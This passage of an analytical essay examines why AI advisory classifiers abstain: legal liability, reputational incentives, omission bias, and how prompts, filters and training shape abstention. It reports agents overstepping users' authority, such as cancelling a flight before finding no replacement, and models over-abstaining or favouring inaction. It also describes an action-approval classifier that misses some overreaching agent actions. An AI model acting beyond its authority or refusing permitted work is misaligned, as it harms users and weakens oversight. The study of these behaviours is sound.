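The directive would matter more to a classifier that ruled on physical actions, such as whether an agent may raise the pressure in a boiler. Abstaining might not protect the operator from liability there. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and this test applies to the whole product, not just one statement. Suppose an operator sells its classifier as a safety check, the classifier returns "no ruling" on a dangerous plan, and the agent goes ahead by default and injures a worker. The worker could argue that the failure to rule was the defect. The operator could reply that the directive does not treat information as a product, and that a ruling is only information. Courts have not yet decided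 between these arguments.

The European Union also proposed an AI Liability Directive but scrapped it, as Ashurst's *AI* notes. The law of each member state therefore mostly governs claims for financial loss from a wrong ruling.

### When silence breaks a duty

*Hedley Byrne* protects people who stay silent when they have no contractual or fiduciary duty to advise. An operator that has promised to rule can break its promise by abstaining. Suppose its contract with the retailer guarantees a ruling on 95% of complete queries about the data policy, with a payment for each one it misses. The contract then sets c, the cost of an abstention. In the invented example, a payment of about 0.8 units would be enough to make the operator rule on the queries at 0.90 confidence. But operators usually write these contracts, and a standard form might promise only reasonable efforts or limit compensation to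 a month's fees.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that, under English law, professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it. In the retailer's case, this liability would fall on its lawyers, not on the classifier's operator. The operator would receive more queries but face no greater penalty for abstaining. A lawyer who got "no ruling" could at least show that they had asked.

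Another exception is the duty to warn. The common law does not generally require strangers to warn each other of danger, but it may if they have a special relationship or if one of them created the danger. A woman has sued OpenAI over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI answers that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. For a classifier, the problem is more likely to be an earlier mistake. Suppose the operator discovers that a "permitted" ruling it gave last month was wrong, and knows that the retailer's agent still relies on it every day. By keeping quiet, the operator would prolong a danger it created. The taskforce's statement similarly suggests that developers could be liable where they have created a "source of danger",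 and that issuing software updates could help to establish a duty of care, as the law firm A&O Shearman reports.

A refusal can also be discriminatory. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a business that serves the public must not refuse someone a service because of race, religion or certain other characteristics. The Act also covers policies that apply to everyone but put one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the business can justify them. An operator might break this rule unintentionally if its classifier learned mainly from conventional loan agreements. The classifier will probably be less confident about Islamic finance, and a single confidence threshold will then produce more abstentions for Muslim customers. The operator could defend itself by showing that its rulings on those queries would have been less accurate, but only if it has tested their accuracy.

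### Rulings from one machine to another

The law on rulings that an AI system gives to an AI agent is untested. Few AI liability cases of any kind had reached the English courts by July 2026, according to 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). In the cases against Air Canada and OpenAI, a person read the AI system's answer and acted on it.

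When an agent requests the ruling, it is less clear who relied on it. Since AI systems have no legal personality, a court would presumably treat the agent's reliance as the retailer's, even if nobody at the retailer saw the answer. It would then have to decide whether the reliance was reasonable. The tribunal in *Moffatt* saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. An agent could check a ruling against the statute and two rival classifiers in a few seconds, so a court might expect it to. English courts can also reduce damages when the claimant contributed to the loss, as Freshfields notes, and a retailer may have contributed if it told its agent to act on any "permitted" without further checks. But logs would record the agent's query and its next action, which would make its reliance easier to prove than a person's.

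This uncertainty itself favours abstention. An operator that cannot estimate what it would lose from a wrong ruling may plan for a very large loss, but it can be fairly sure of losing almost nothing by abstaining.

### Mistakes are easier to see than abstentions

A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous and inaccurate medical advice that led the pastor to delay getting care until a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Whatever the court decides, a newspaper can tell the story in a paragraph, because there is a victim, an injury and a written record of what the chatbot said. Moffatt also had a written record, a screenshot, and an Air Canada employee who was shown it admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

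Suppose ChatGPT had declined to discuss the pastor's symptoms, and the pastor had put off seeing a doctor anyway. The record would contain no false statement, and people would be more likely to blame the illness or the patient. It would be even harder to identify the people who would have received a correct answer. The agents that asked cannot tell which of their declined queries would have received a correct ruling, and neither can the operator unless it records what the classifier would have answered. The harm is also divided into small losses, such as a delayed order or an hour of a lawyer's time, so few of those affected have much reason to complain.

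Refusals attract more attention when an operator or a legislature announces them as a policy. People could criticise the first version of New York's bill before it harmed anyone, because they could read it and see who would lose access to advice. An operator that declares a no-ruling area invites the same kind of criticism, but it can avoid this by quietly raising its threshold for ruling, even if it ends up declining more queries.

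### Regulators who avoid criticism

Officials face a similar imbalance, and there is some evidence of how they respond. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models regulators who want to do a good job but also care what future employers and professional peers think of them. "Minimal squawk" is an older phrase for the habit of making whichever decision draws the fewest complaints.

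In the model, an electricity company's costs may have fallen or risen. The regulator sees an imperfect signal of which happened, and can either open a review to cut the company's prices or do nothing.

| The company's costs | Regulator opens a review | Regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Right | Wrong, but the company keeps quiet |
| High | Wrong, and the company complains publicly | Right |

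Some regulators read the signal better than others. Regulators know how good they are, but outsiders have to judge from what they see. Suppose that able regulators are right 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, that the two types are equally common, and that both follow their signals. (These figures are invented, but the calculation follows Leaver's.) A review that turns out to be right raises outsiders' estimate of the chance that the regulator is able from 50% to 60%, and one that turns out to be wrong lowers it to 20%. If there is no review, the estimate stays at 50%.

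An able regulator can expect a review to bring the estimated chance that it is able to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%, so opening one helps its reputation. For a less able regulator the figure is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20% = 44%, so doing nothing is better for its reputation. If a less able regulator values a reputation for ability more than about 3.3 times as much as making the right decision, it will sometimes do nothing despite having evidence that a review is needed. Less able regulators will not always do nothing, because opening a review would then prove that a regulator was able, and they would all want to open one.

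Applied to classifiers, the model suggests that operators with the best systems have the least to fear from ruling, because their rulings will show how good their systems are. Defensive abstention should be most common among operators who expect to do worse than outsiders assume. It should be less common if all systems are more accurate. If the more able operators were right 99% of the time and the less able 90%, the less able would start to abstain only if reputation mattered to them about 41 times as much as the decision.

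Leaver tested the model on 99 privately owned electricity companies in 39 US states between 1982 and 1990. The state commissions that regulate such companies differ in how long their members serve. Members on short terms will soon need another job, so Leaver reasoned that they would care more about their reputations. If members avoid reviews to avoid criticism, longer terms should lead to more reviews when companies' costs are falling. A rival theory, that companies bribe members and can do so more easily when members serve longer, predicts fewer reviews.

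Longer terms went with more reviews. Lengthening a term from five years to six raised the estimated probability of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The rise was about 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. Reviews also fell more steeply in states that changed the length of their terms, mostly by shortening them, than in states that kept terms of six years or more. The share of companies under review fell from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990 in the first group and from 57% to 25% in the second, though the difference between these falls was only weakly significant.

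An extra year was also associated with lower household electricity bills. Leaver estimated the saving at about $20 per household per year, but this assumes that a home uses 105 million BTU of electricity (nearly 31,000 kilowatt-hours), about three times what a typical American home uses. A saving of around $7 is therefore more plausible.

The study is clearer evidence against the bribery theory than for the alternative. Leaver had no direct measure of how much regulators worried about criticism and relied on the length of their terms instead. The records did not consistently show whether the commission or the company had asked for a review, although the lower bills suggest that companies seeking higher prices were not behind the result. Members who serve longer also gain experience, which might make them more likely to open reviews. Leaver's best evidence against this explanation is that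 reviews dropped as soon as states shortened terms, before commissions could have lost any experience, but the study could not rule it out.

The comparison with classifiers is also loose. A company that runs a classifier does not serve a fixed term, although the managers who set its threshold have careers to think about. The regulators faced one well-organised critic that complained about only one kind of mistake, whereas a classifier's operator may hear from customers when the classifier wrongly permits something and from retailers when it wrongly forbids something. Both groups have less reason to complain when it abstains.

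### Blame for acting and for holding back

People might blame an adviser less for an abstention even if they could see its results. Psychologists call this omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than the same harm from a failure to act. *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) reports a classic experiment about a tennis player who wants an opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a restaurant's salad dressing. In one version, the player recommends the dressing. In the other, the opponent orders it unprompted and the player says nothing. Participants often judged the recommendation to be worse, although the intention and the result were the same. In an earlier experiment by Ritov and Baron, many people said they would refuse to vaccinate a child even when the hypothetical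 vaccine was less likely to kill than the disease.

These experiments concerned people, and robots may be judged differently. Starr, Malle and Williams asked participants to imagine a runaway train in a coal mine. It will kill four miners unless a repairman diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. The repairman asks an assistant for advice. Depending on the version, the assistant was a human or a robot, and recommended either switching the train or leaving it alone. Participants then rated how much blame the assistant deserved, from 0 to 10. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, report these averages:

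| Adviser | Blame for recommending action | Blame for recommending inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.30 | 3.39 |
| Robot | 4.16 | 5.26 |

Robots received more blame than humans overall, and the evidence for a difference was strongest when the advice was to do nothing. This seems to contradict the idea that an AI adviser can avoid blame by being passive, although the experiment could not establish whether people blamed the robot more for recommending inaction than for recommending action. The averages differed by about a point, but the statistical test was inconclusive. The results for trust were clearer, since participants trusted advisers who recommended action considerably more than those who recommended inaction.

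A robot that says "leave the train alone" is giving a definite answer, closest to a ruling of "forbidden", rather than abstaining. The experiment therefore suggests that an operator may be blamed for forbidding too much, which would give it a reason to prefer "no ruling". But the experiment didn't test a robot that declined to advise. The experiment on withheld financial advice included an AI that abstained, but its participants never saw a bad outcome that they could blame on anyone.

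In earlier studies that Starr and colleagues summarise, the machine made the decision itself. People blamed a mechanical-looking robot more for doing nothing than for acting, but they blamed an AI without a body more for acting, as they did humans. An advisory classifier has no body, so these findings give some support to the view that its operator will get less blame if the classifier declines to rule. However, the studies concern a machine acting in an emergency with lives at stake, which is very different from answering a query about a delivery contract.

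The experiments also measure how much people blame the machine, but the threshold depends on how much they blame the operator. Of the participants who read about a robot adviser, 39% rejected the idea that a robot could be blamed, and Starr and colleagues excluded their answers from the analysis. These participants may be the most likely to blame the company behind the machine. After an abstention, they might instead blame whoever decided what the agent should do when it gets no ruling, which in the furniture example is the retailer.

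## How an operator's caution reaches the model

An operator's fear of lawsuits affects a language model only if the operator changes something in the system. The operator can list topics on which the model must not rule, reword the model's instructions, name "no ruling" as a possible reply, change the scoring used in training, or add a filter that withholds low-confidence answers. Researchers have tested most of these methods on language models that answer factual or mathematical questions. None of the experiments used an advisory classifier, and most used small or older models.

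### Excluded topics and cautious wording

The simplest method is a list of topics. The operator of the furniture retailer's classifier might list health data and foreign taxes, and a short program would return "no ruling" to any query about them. Coverage falls to zero on those topics and stays the same elsewhere. If the operator publishes the list, it has declared a no-ruling area. If it keeps the list secret, outsiders can look for it by sending questions with obvious answers. For example, if the classifier gives no ruling on whether a retailer may post its customers' medical records on its home page, it is probably following a list.

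Operators also write standing instructions, which the model receives with every query. A line such as "rule only when you are certain" can affect its answers on every topic. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, varied such wording for one open model, GPT-OSS-20B. Instructions that praised caution reduced confident wrong answers, while instructions that praised competence led to shorter, riskier answers.

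Outsiders rarely see these instructions. They could send the same few hundred queries every week and watch for a sudden rise in abstentions, but this would not show whether new instructions, a new model or a higher threshold had caused it.

### Naming the option to abstain

The most powerful line in the instructions may be the one that offers abstention as a reply. Moon gave 500 short factual questions to twelve versions of four small open models. The prompt usually stated a scoring rule under which a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned nothing and an abstention earned a fraction of a point equal to the threshold. In half of the conditions, Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average abstention rates were:

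| Stated threshold | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by at least 50 points in every row. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should also have raised abstention, but it fell slightly with the line and by 5.5 points without it. A rate of 93% leaves little room for an increase, but Moon also tested four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 points to their rates.

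The models might have ignored the threshold because they could not estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. To test this, Moon gave the twelve versions their own answers, each with a stated probability of being correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the versions averaged 0.037.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, found a similar effect on questions about mostly obscure facts. GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions when the prompt did not mention abstaining, and 29% when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. The share answered fell from almost 100% to 70% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and from 96% to 0.2% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

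After each abstention, Zong and colleagues made the model give its best guess to see what it had withheld. By abstaining, GPT-5 mini withheld 88% of its wrong answers but also 53% of its right ones. How often it answered depended on the prompt's wording. With a fuller prompt that also stated points for each outcome and listed principles such as truthfulness, it answered 56% of questions when it had to report its confidence and only 25% when it didn't have to.

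An advisory classifier must be able to reply "no ruling", so its operator could get many abstentions without intending to be especially cautious. Outsiders can usually learn from the documentation that this reply exists, but not how strongly the instructions recommend it.

### Raising the stated penalty

An operator who writes a larger penalty for errors into the prompt may not make the model abstain more often. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* on models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini. A right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged up to 100 points. At the highest penalty, answering improves the expected score only if the model is at least 99% sure. Abstention rates hardly changed as the penalty rose, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions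 that the models mostly got wrong. Telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer also made almost no difference.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice maths questions, so that abstaining was always right. The results here cover the questions that each model had reliably answered correctly in their original form. GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option about 13% of the time, whether the penalty was half a point, one point or two. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 23.5% of the time when the prompt stated only the penalty, and 12.8% when the prompt also told it to abstain if no option was valid. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the figures were 31.2% and 9.1%. With the instruction to abstain, GPT-5 still chose a wrong option 10.2% of the time, and Claude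 Sonnet 5 did so 19.4% of the time.

A reward for abstaining may do more than a penalty for errors. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty from 1 point to 100, the share of errors that GPT-5 mini avoided by abstaining stayed between 47% and 48%. When they instead raised the reward for abstaining from 0.4 points to 40, that share rose to 78%, and the share of right answers that the model gave rather than withheld fell from 90% to 68%. But a right answer still earned only one point, so a model trying to maximize its score would never have answered when abstaining earned 40. In Moon's experiment, the threshold was also the reward for abstaining, and raising it had almost no effect. Moon suggests that the existence of a reward may matter more than its size.

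Larger models may follow stated thresholds better. Moon describes a 2026 case study by Kalai's group in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. In another experiment that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

If advisory classifiers behave like these models, their coverage may depend more on the wording of the prompt than on how much the operator stands to lose. An operator might double the penalty stated in the prompt after its insurer raises its premium and see no change in coverage. Adding a line about when to reply "no ruling" might cut coverage by half. A law that halved the operator's liability might not increase coverage until someone rewrote the prompt.

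### Filters outside the model

An outside filter is separate software that carries out the two-stage check Schuster describes, withholding the model's low-confidence rulings. It needs an estimate of confidence, which can be a figure written in the model's output, the probability the model assigns to "true" when prompted to judge whether its answer is correct, or a score from a separately trained checker.

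A filter responds to the threshold because raising it can never release more answers. Moon tried a filter based on the models' judgements of whether their own answers were true, adjusted using questions with known answers. It released 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. With the "I abstain" line, the same models answered 7% to 9% of questions at all three thresholds.

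Wang and colleagues also applied the correct threshold afterwards to each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised GPT-5 mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where always abstaining scores zero. All ten models improved, but they still scored below zero because their stated confidence was too high.

If a service reports its confidence with each ruling, the lowest figure it reports will reveal the threshold. If it does not, outsiders can send it queries of varying difficulty on many topics. A confidence filter should make the service abstain more often as queries get harder, whereas a topic list makes it abstain on easy queries too. An auditor with access to the operator's systems could also examine the withheld rulings, if the operator has stored them.

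### Training a model to abstain

An operator can instead train the model to decide when to abstain, by showing it example replies or scoring its answers. A small amount of data may be enough. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, changed the replies in 2.5% of the training examples for four small open models, choosing examples that they expected to influence abstention. The models declined more unanswerable questions when the new replies were abstentions and fewer when they were answers.

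Outsiders would find this kind of change the hardest to identify. They might notice that a new version of the model abstains more often, but they could not trace the increase to the training data without the operator's help.

Trained caution can also be fragile. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to abstain according to a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, which was absent from its training, the model answered 1% of questions. It answered at least 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question.

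A fair comparison of trained abstention with an outside filter requires equal coverage, meaning that both release the same share of answers. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the filter to match the trained model's coverage before comparing their error rates. It uses three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

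One established training method, TruthRL, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Models trained this way made fewer errors than the original models with a filter that withheld some answers, when both answered the same share of questions. However, the trained models were no better at deciding what to withhold. About 84% of the withheld answers would have been wrong, both with TruthRL and with the best filter. The training helped mainly by making the answers more accurate.

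Zhang and colleagues then trained the original models only to answer accurately and added a filter afterwards. At equal coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, and 8.1 and 9.4 points lower than with two other methods of training models to abstain. But the filtered models did better than TruthRL in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The filter is also more practical because an operator can change its threshold at any time. Retraining with TruthRL using different rewards for abstaining, from −0.5 to 0.5, changed coverage by less than 5 points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set.

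*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* also favours filtering answers after the model has produced them. It found no consistent gain from several ways of training Qwen3-14B to abstain. Training a separate checker to judge the model's answers worked better. Compared with a filter based on the model's own judgement, the checker raised coverage on a set of trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among released answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. An operator can therefore sometimes reduce wrong rulings without declining more queries, if it is willing to pay for a better checker.

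### A guessing model inside a cautious service

Developers of language models often face the opposite pressure, since most popular tests give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model is sure of 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It can expect 70 points if it guesses and 60 if it abstains, so a developer that wants a high score has a reason to train it to guess.

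Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a special test for invented answers would not solve this, because most other tests would still reward guessing. They contrast guessing with a harmless habit such as starting too many replies with "Certainly", which a single test can discourage because dropping it barely lowers scores on other tests. They therefore want the mainstream tests to penalise errors.

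The operator of a classifier may have bought its model from such a developer and added its own filter. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* reports that when the prompt stated a threshold and left the decision to Qwen3-14B, the model answered 79.4% of the trivia questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. At the same thresholds, a filter based on the model's own judgement released answers to only 20.2% of the questions. Users of such a service would see frequent abstentions, even though the underlying model guesses readily.

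This combination can work well. When Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy, they gave 1 point for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". These models did best once a filter was added. The training often weakened the models' own signals of confidence, most clearly in Llama 3.1 8B, but a checker fitted to the newly trained model largely made up for this. An operator that installs a new model but keeps its old checker might let through more errors. It might then raise the threshold, when refitting the checker would be better.

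### A leaning towards inaction and "no"

Some caution may come from the model itself. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) asked several language models to advise on moral dilemmas or predict what people would do, and compared the results with people's own answers. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, describes one study with 285 Americans and 22 dilemmas, and a second with 490 people. The models showed stronger omission bias than people did, usually favouring inaction. All except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice about the same action. Both biases persisted in more naturalistic cases, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

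For a classifier, these biases would mostly affect which ruling it gives. A leaning towards "no" produces too many prohibitions if the operator asks "May the agent do this?" and too many permissions if the operator asks "Does any rule forbid this?" An operator can test for the problem by asking both questions about the same plan. The study gives little reason to expect more "no ruling" replies, because "no" is a definite answer. Its dilemmas also involve conflicting moral principles, and a model may be less biased when it has a written data policy to apply.

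*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) has since tested eight newer models on 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions. In one version of an example dilemma, a friend waits for permission to put down an injured deer. In the other, the friend will do it unless someone objects. A model that recommends doing nothing in both versions shows omission bias, because it has accepted opposite outcomes. The rate of omission bias ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In each of three model families, the larger model had a lower rate than the smaller one. The rate was 49% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11% for the 70B version. In Qwen3.5, the newest family tested, it was 27% for the 9B version and 17% for the 27B version.

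These rates overstate the bias in ordinary dilemmas because Lee and colleagues chose contentious ones. The average was about 30% on the chosen dilemmas and 17% on a random sample. In both versions, doing nothing meant answering "no", so the test cannot separate omission bias from a tendency to answer "no". Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the least omission bias, recommended stepping in for both versions of 23% of the dilemmas.

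The order of reasoning also affected omission bias, which fell on average when models stated a moral principle before answering and rose when they gave a tentative answer first and then argued against it. A classifier might do better if it had to identify the relevant rule before choosing a ruling, but nobody has tested this. Such results can be sensitive to small details. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements could change when the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" became "(A)" and "(B)".

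### Fewer rulings without fewer serious mistakes

More abstention does not always make the remaining answers much more reliable. Zong and colleagues also tested GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA Verified, a set of hard factual questions. Inviting the model to say "I don't know" cut the share of questions it answered from 100% to 15.7%, but the share of its answers that were wrong fell only from 87.3% to 82.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Because the model answered far fewer questions, wrong answers per 100 questions fell from about 87 to 13, and right answers from about 13 to 3.

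Filters can fail in the same way on unfamiliar questions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* tested filters on a different set of questions from the one used to adjust them. Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 cut the simpler filter's coverage from 21.2% to a single answer out of 500, which was wrong. The trained checker's coverage fell from 14.7% to 4.3%, and about a third of the answers it still released were wrong, although its threshold should have kept errors below 15%.

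A confidence filter cannot catch errors made with high confidence, and these can be common. On Humanity's Last Exam, Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash reported an average confidence of 89%, with a typical gap of about 50 points between its confidence and its accuracy. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) suggests one reason. Models in that experiment chose an answer, rated their confidence and later decided whether to commit to the answer or abstain. The ratings were more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right.

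The most harmful mistake may be one of these confident ones. Suppose the retailer's classifier misreads "delivery partners" in the privacy notice and rules with 98% confidence that the agent may give suppliers every customer's full purchase history. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% would withhold many correct rulings about packaging but still let this mistake through. A second check on queries that involve personal data would be more likely to catch it, without affecting rulings on packaging.

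## What agents lose when no ruling comes

Suppose a furniture retailer's agent asks a classifier whether it may pass customers' delivery details to a new supplier, and the classifier gives no ruling. The agent can send the details anyway, withhold them, ask someone at the retailer or try another classifier. How much it loses depends on which of these it does and how much better its choice would have been with a ruling.

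### The value of a ruling

The value of a ruling is the result an agent can expect when choosing with it, minus the result it can expect when choosing without it. In an example with invented figures, the new contract will earn the retailer $1,000 if the plan is permitted. If the plan is forbidden, sending the details will cost the retailer $4,000 in fines and lost customers. Holding back earns and costs nothing. The classifier's rulings are right 95% of the time, whether the plan is permitted or forbidden.

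Suppose the agent thinks the plan is 70% likely to be permitted. Without a ruling, going ahead has an expected value of 0.7 × $1,000 − 0.3 × $4,000 = −$500, so the agent should hold back. With a ruling, it would go ahead only after "permitted", giving it a 66.5% chance (0.7 × 0.95) of earning $1,000 and a 1.5% chance (0.3 × 0.05) of losing $4,000. The ruling is therefore worth an expected $605.

| Agent's own estimate that the plan is permitted | Best choice without a ruling | Expected result without a ruling | Expected result with a ruling | Value of the ruling |
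|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Hold back | $0 | $30 | $30 |
| 70% | Hold back | $0 | $605 | $605 |
| 80% | Either | $0 | $720 | $720 |
| 90% | Go ahead | $500 | $835 | $335 |
| 99% | Go ahead | $950 | $950 | $0 |

A ruling is worth most to an agent who is 80% sure the conduct is permitted, because that agent has no reason to prefer either choice. At 99%, a ruling is worth nothing because the agent would do better to go ahead even after a "forbidden", though a "permitted" might still be useful as proof of care. Questions that leave agents undecided are probably often hard for the classifier too, so it may abstain most often where agents most need an answer. Rulings on hard questions are less reliable but can still be worth having. If the classifier were right only 80% of the time, its ruling would be worth $480 to the agent who is 80% sure.

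The table's figures are for an agent that makes the best choice open to it when no ruling comes. An abstention can cost more if the agent follows a fixed default instead. If the retailer has told its agent to go ahead whenever no ruling comes, the agent at 70% loses $500 on average, and a ruling would have been worth $1,105.

An agent can limit its loss by asking a person. If a lawyer at the retailer could give an equally reliable answer for $200 of working time, the abstention would cost the agent at 70% only $200. But the agent at 20% would not ask, because the answer would be worth only $30. Agents will seldom take such small questions to a lawyer, although a classifier could answer them for almost nothing.

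Trying another classifier is cheaper, but its operator may fear the same lawsuits and have it abstain on the same questions. An agent that keeps asking until a classifier permits its plan will also tend to find one that permits it by mistake. If three classifiers each wrongly permit 5% of forbidden plans, and their errors are independent, there is a 14% chance that at least one will permit a given forbidden plan.

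### Agents that may ask first

Many operators will assume that an agent without a ruling checks with its user. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested how often agents do so when nobody has told them exactly where their authority ends. Each of its 156 short scenarios has an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. That request reasonably covers moving a file to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, but it may not cover deleting the file permanently.

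Three computer-science students decided what they would want the agent to do when an instruction was unclear. When most of them wanted it not to act, the ten models acted anyway between 20% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) and 59% (GPT-OSS-20B) of the time. When most of the students wanted it to act, the models held back between 19% and 29% of the time. Some agents were therefore much bolder than others, and all were sometimes too cautious. The students agreed with one another only moderately, so their answers are only a reference point.

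Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often than it had chosen to when judging the same scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had chosen to ask for permission in 47.5% of its judgements, but it ended only 4.2% of its tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40% and 6.7%. The experiment does not show why, because the two settings differed in several ways. For example, the tasks did not show the proposed action or mention permission. An agent that has just received "no ruling" has been told that permission is in doubt, so it might ask more often than these agents did. Even so, an operator should not rely on what agents say they would do.

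The wording of an agent's question also affects whether it acts on the reply. When an agent asked a question, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" and let it continue. The agent took the action after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission, but after only a third of questions about timing and 65% of questions that offered an alternative. An agent that asks its legal department "Should we use this supplier, or ship through the depot, and when?" may get a reply and still not know what to do.

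Agents can also notice a problem too late. *AgentAbstain*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), consists of 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change, such as a missing detail or a contradictory record, means it should decline or ask. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. An agent that always acts or always declines would score zero, and one that chooses at random could not exceed 25%. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then reported that they could not complete the booking. The purchasing agent could make the same mistake by ending the old supplier's contract before asking about the new one.

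### When the questions pass to people

The best figures on how people handle such questions come from Anthropic's Claude Code, which used to ask users to approve commands before running them. In auto mode, a classifier makes most of these decisions instead. New sessions on several subscription plans have started in auto mode since August 14, 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier, whose approval is not needed for reading files or for editing them inside the user's project. For other actions, it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a wrong decision. A quick first check blocks when in doubt, and a slower second check examines whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first check alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%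 of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the two together. But the second check also lets more dangerous actions through, and the two together missed 17% of a small set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. An advisory classifier would face many such questions about consent.

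In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier allows or blocks each action and cannot decline to rule. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A wrong block therefore usually means the agent has to make one more attempt. This works well for a command with many substitutes, but it would work less well if the agent were blocked from using a supplier that has no substitute.

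*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. To test whether they were, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in only 6 cases did the tester refuse a command that auto mode allowed. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

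These are the developer's own figures for a product it sells. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had less to lose than real users. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may have made them easier for the classifier to catch. It missed 11% of them, compared with 17% of real cases. Anthropic's engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

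The result is still a problem for an operator that treats human review as a safe fallback. If a classifier abstained on 1,000 queries, 50 of them about forbidden plans, and the retailer's staff stopped only 13.6% of those plans, 43 would go ahead. The staff might do much better if they saw fewer queries. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval but only 3% of the individual commands, which suggests that they pay more attention to large, infrequent decisions. If so, each needless abstention makes staff review the necessary ones a little less carefully.

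People who tire of questions also find ways to stop them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically. A retailer whose agent kept interrupting its lawyers might similarly set it to go ahead by default, and plans the classifier had declined to judge would then proceed without review.

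### Too much caution and too little

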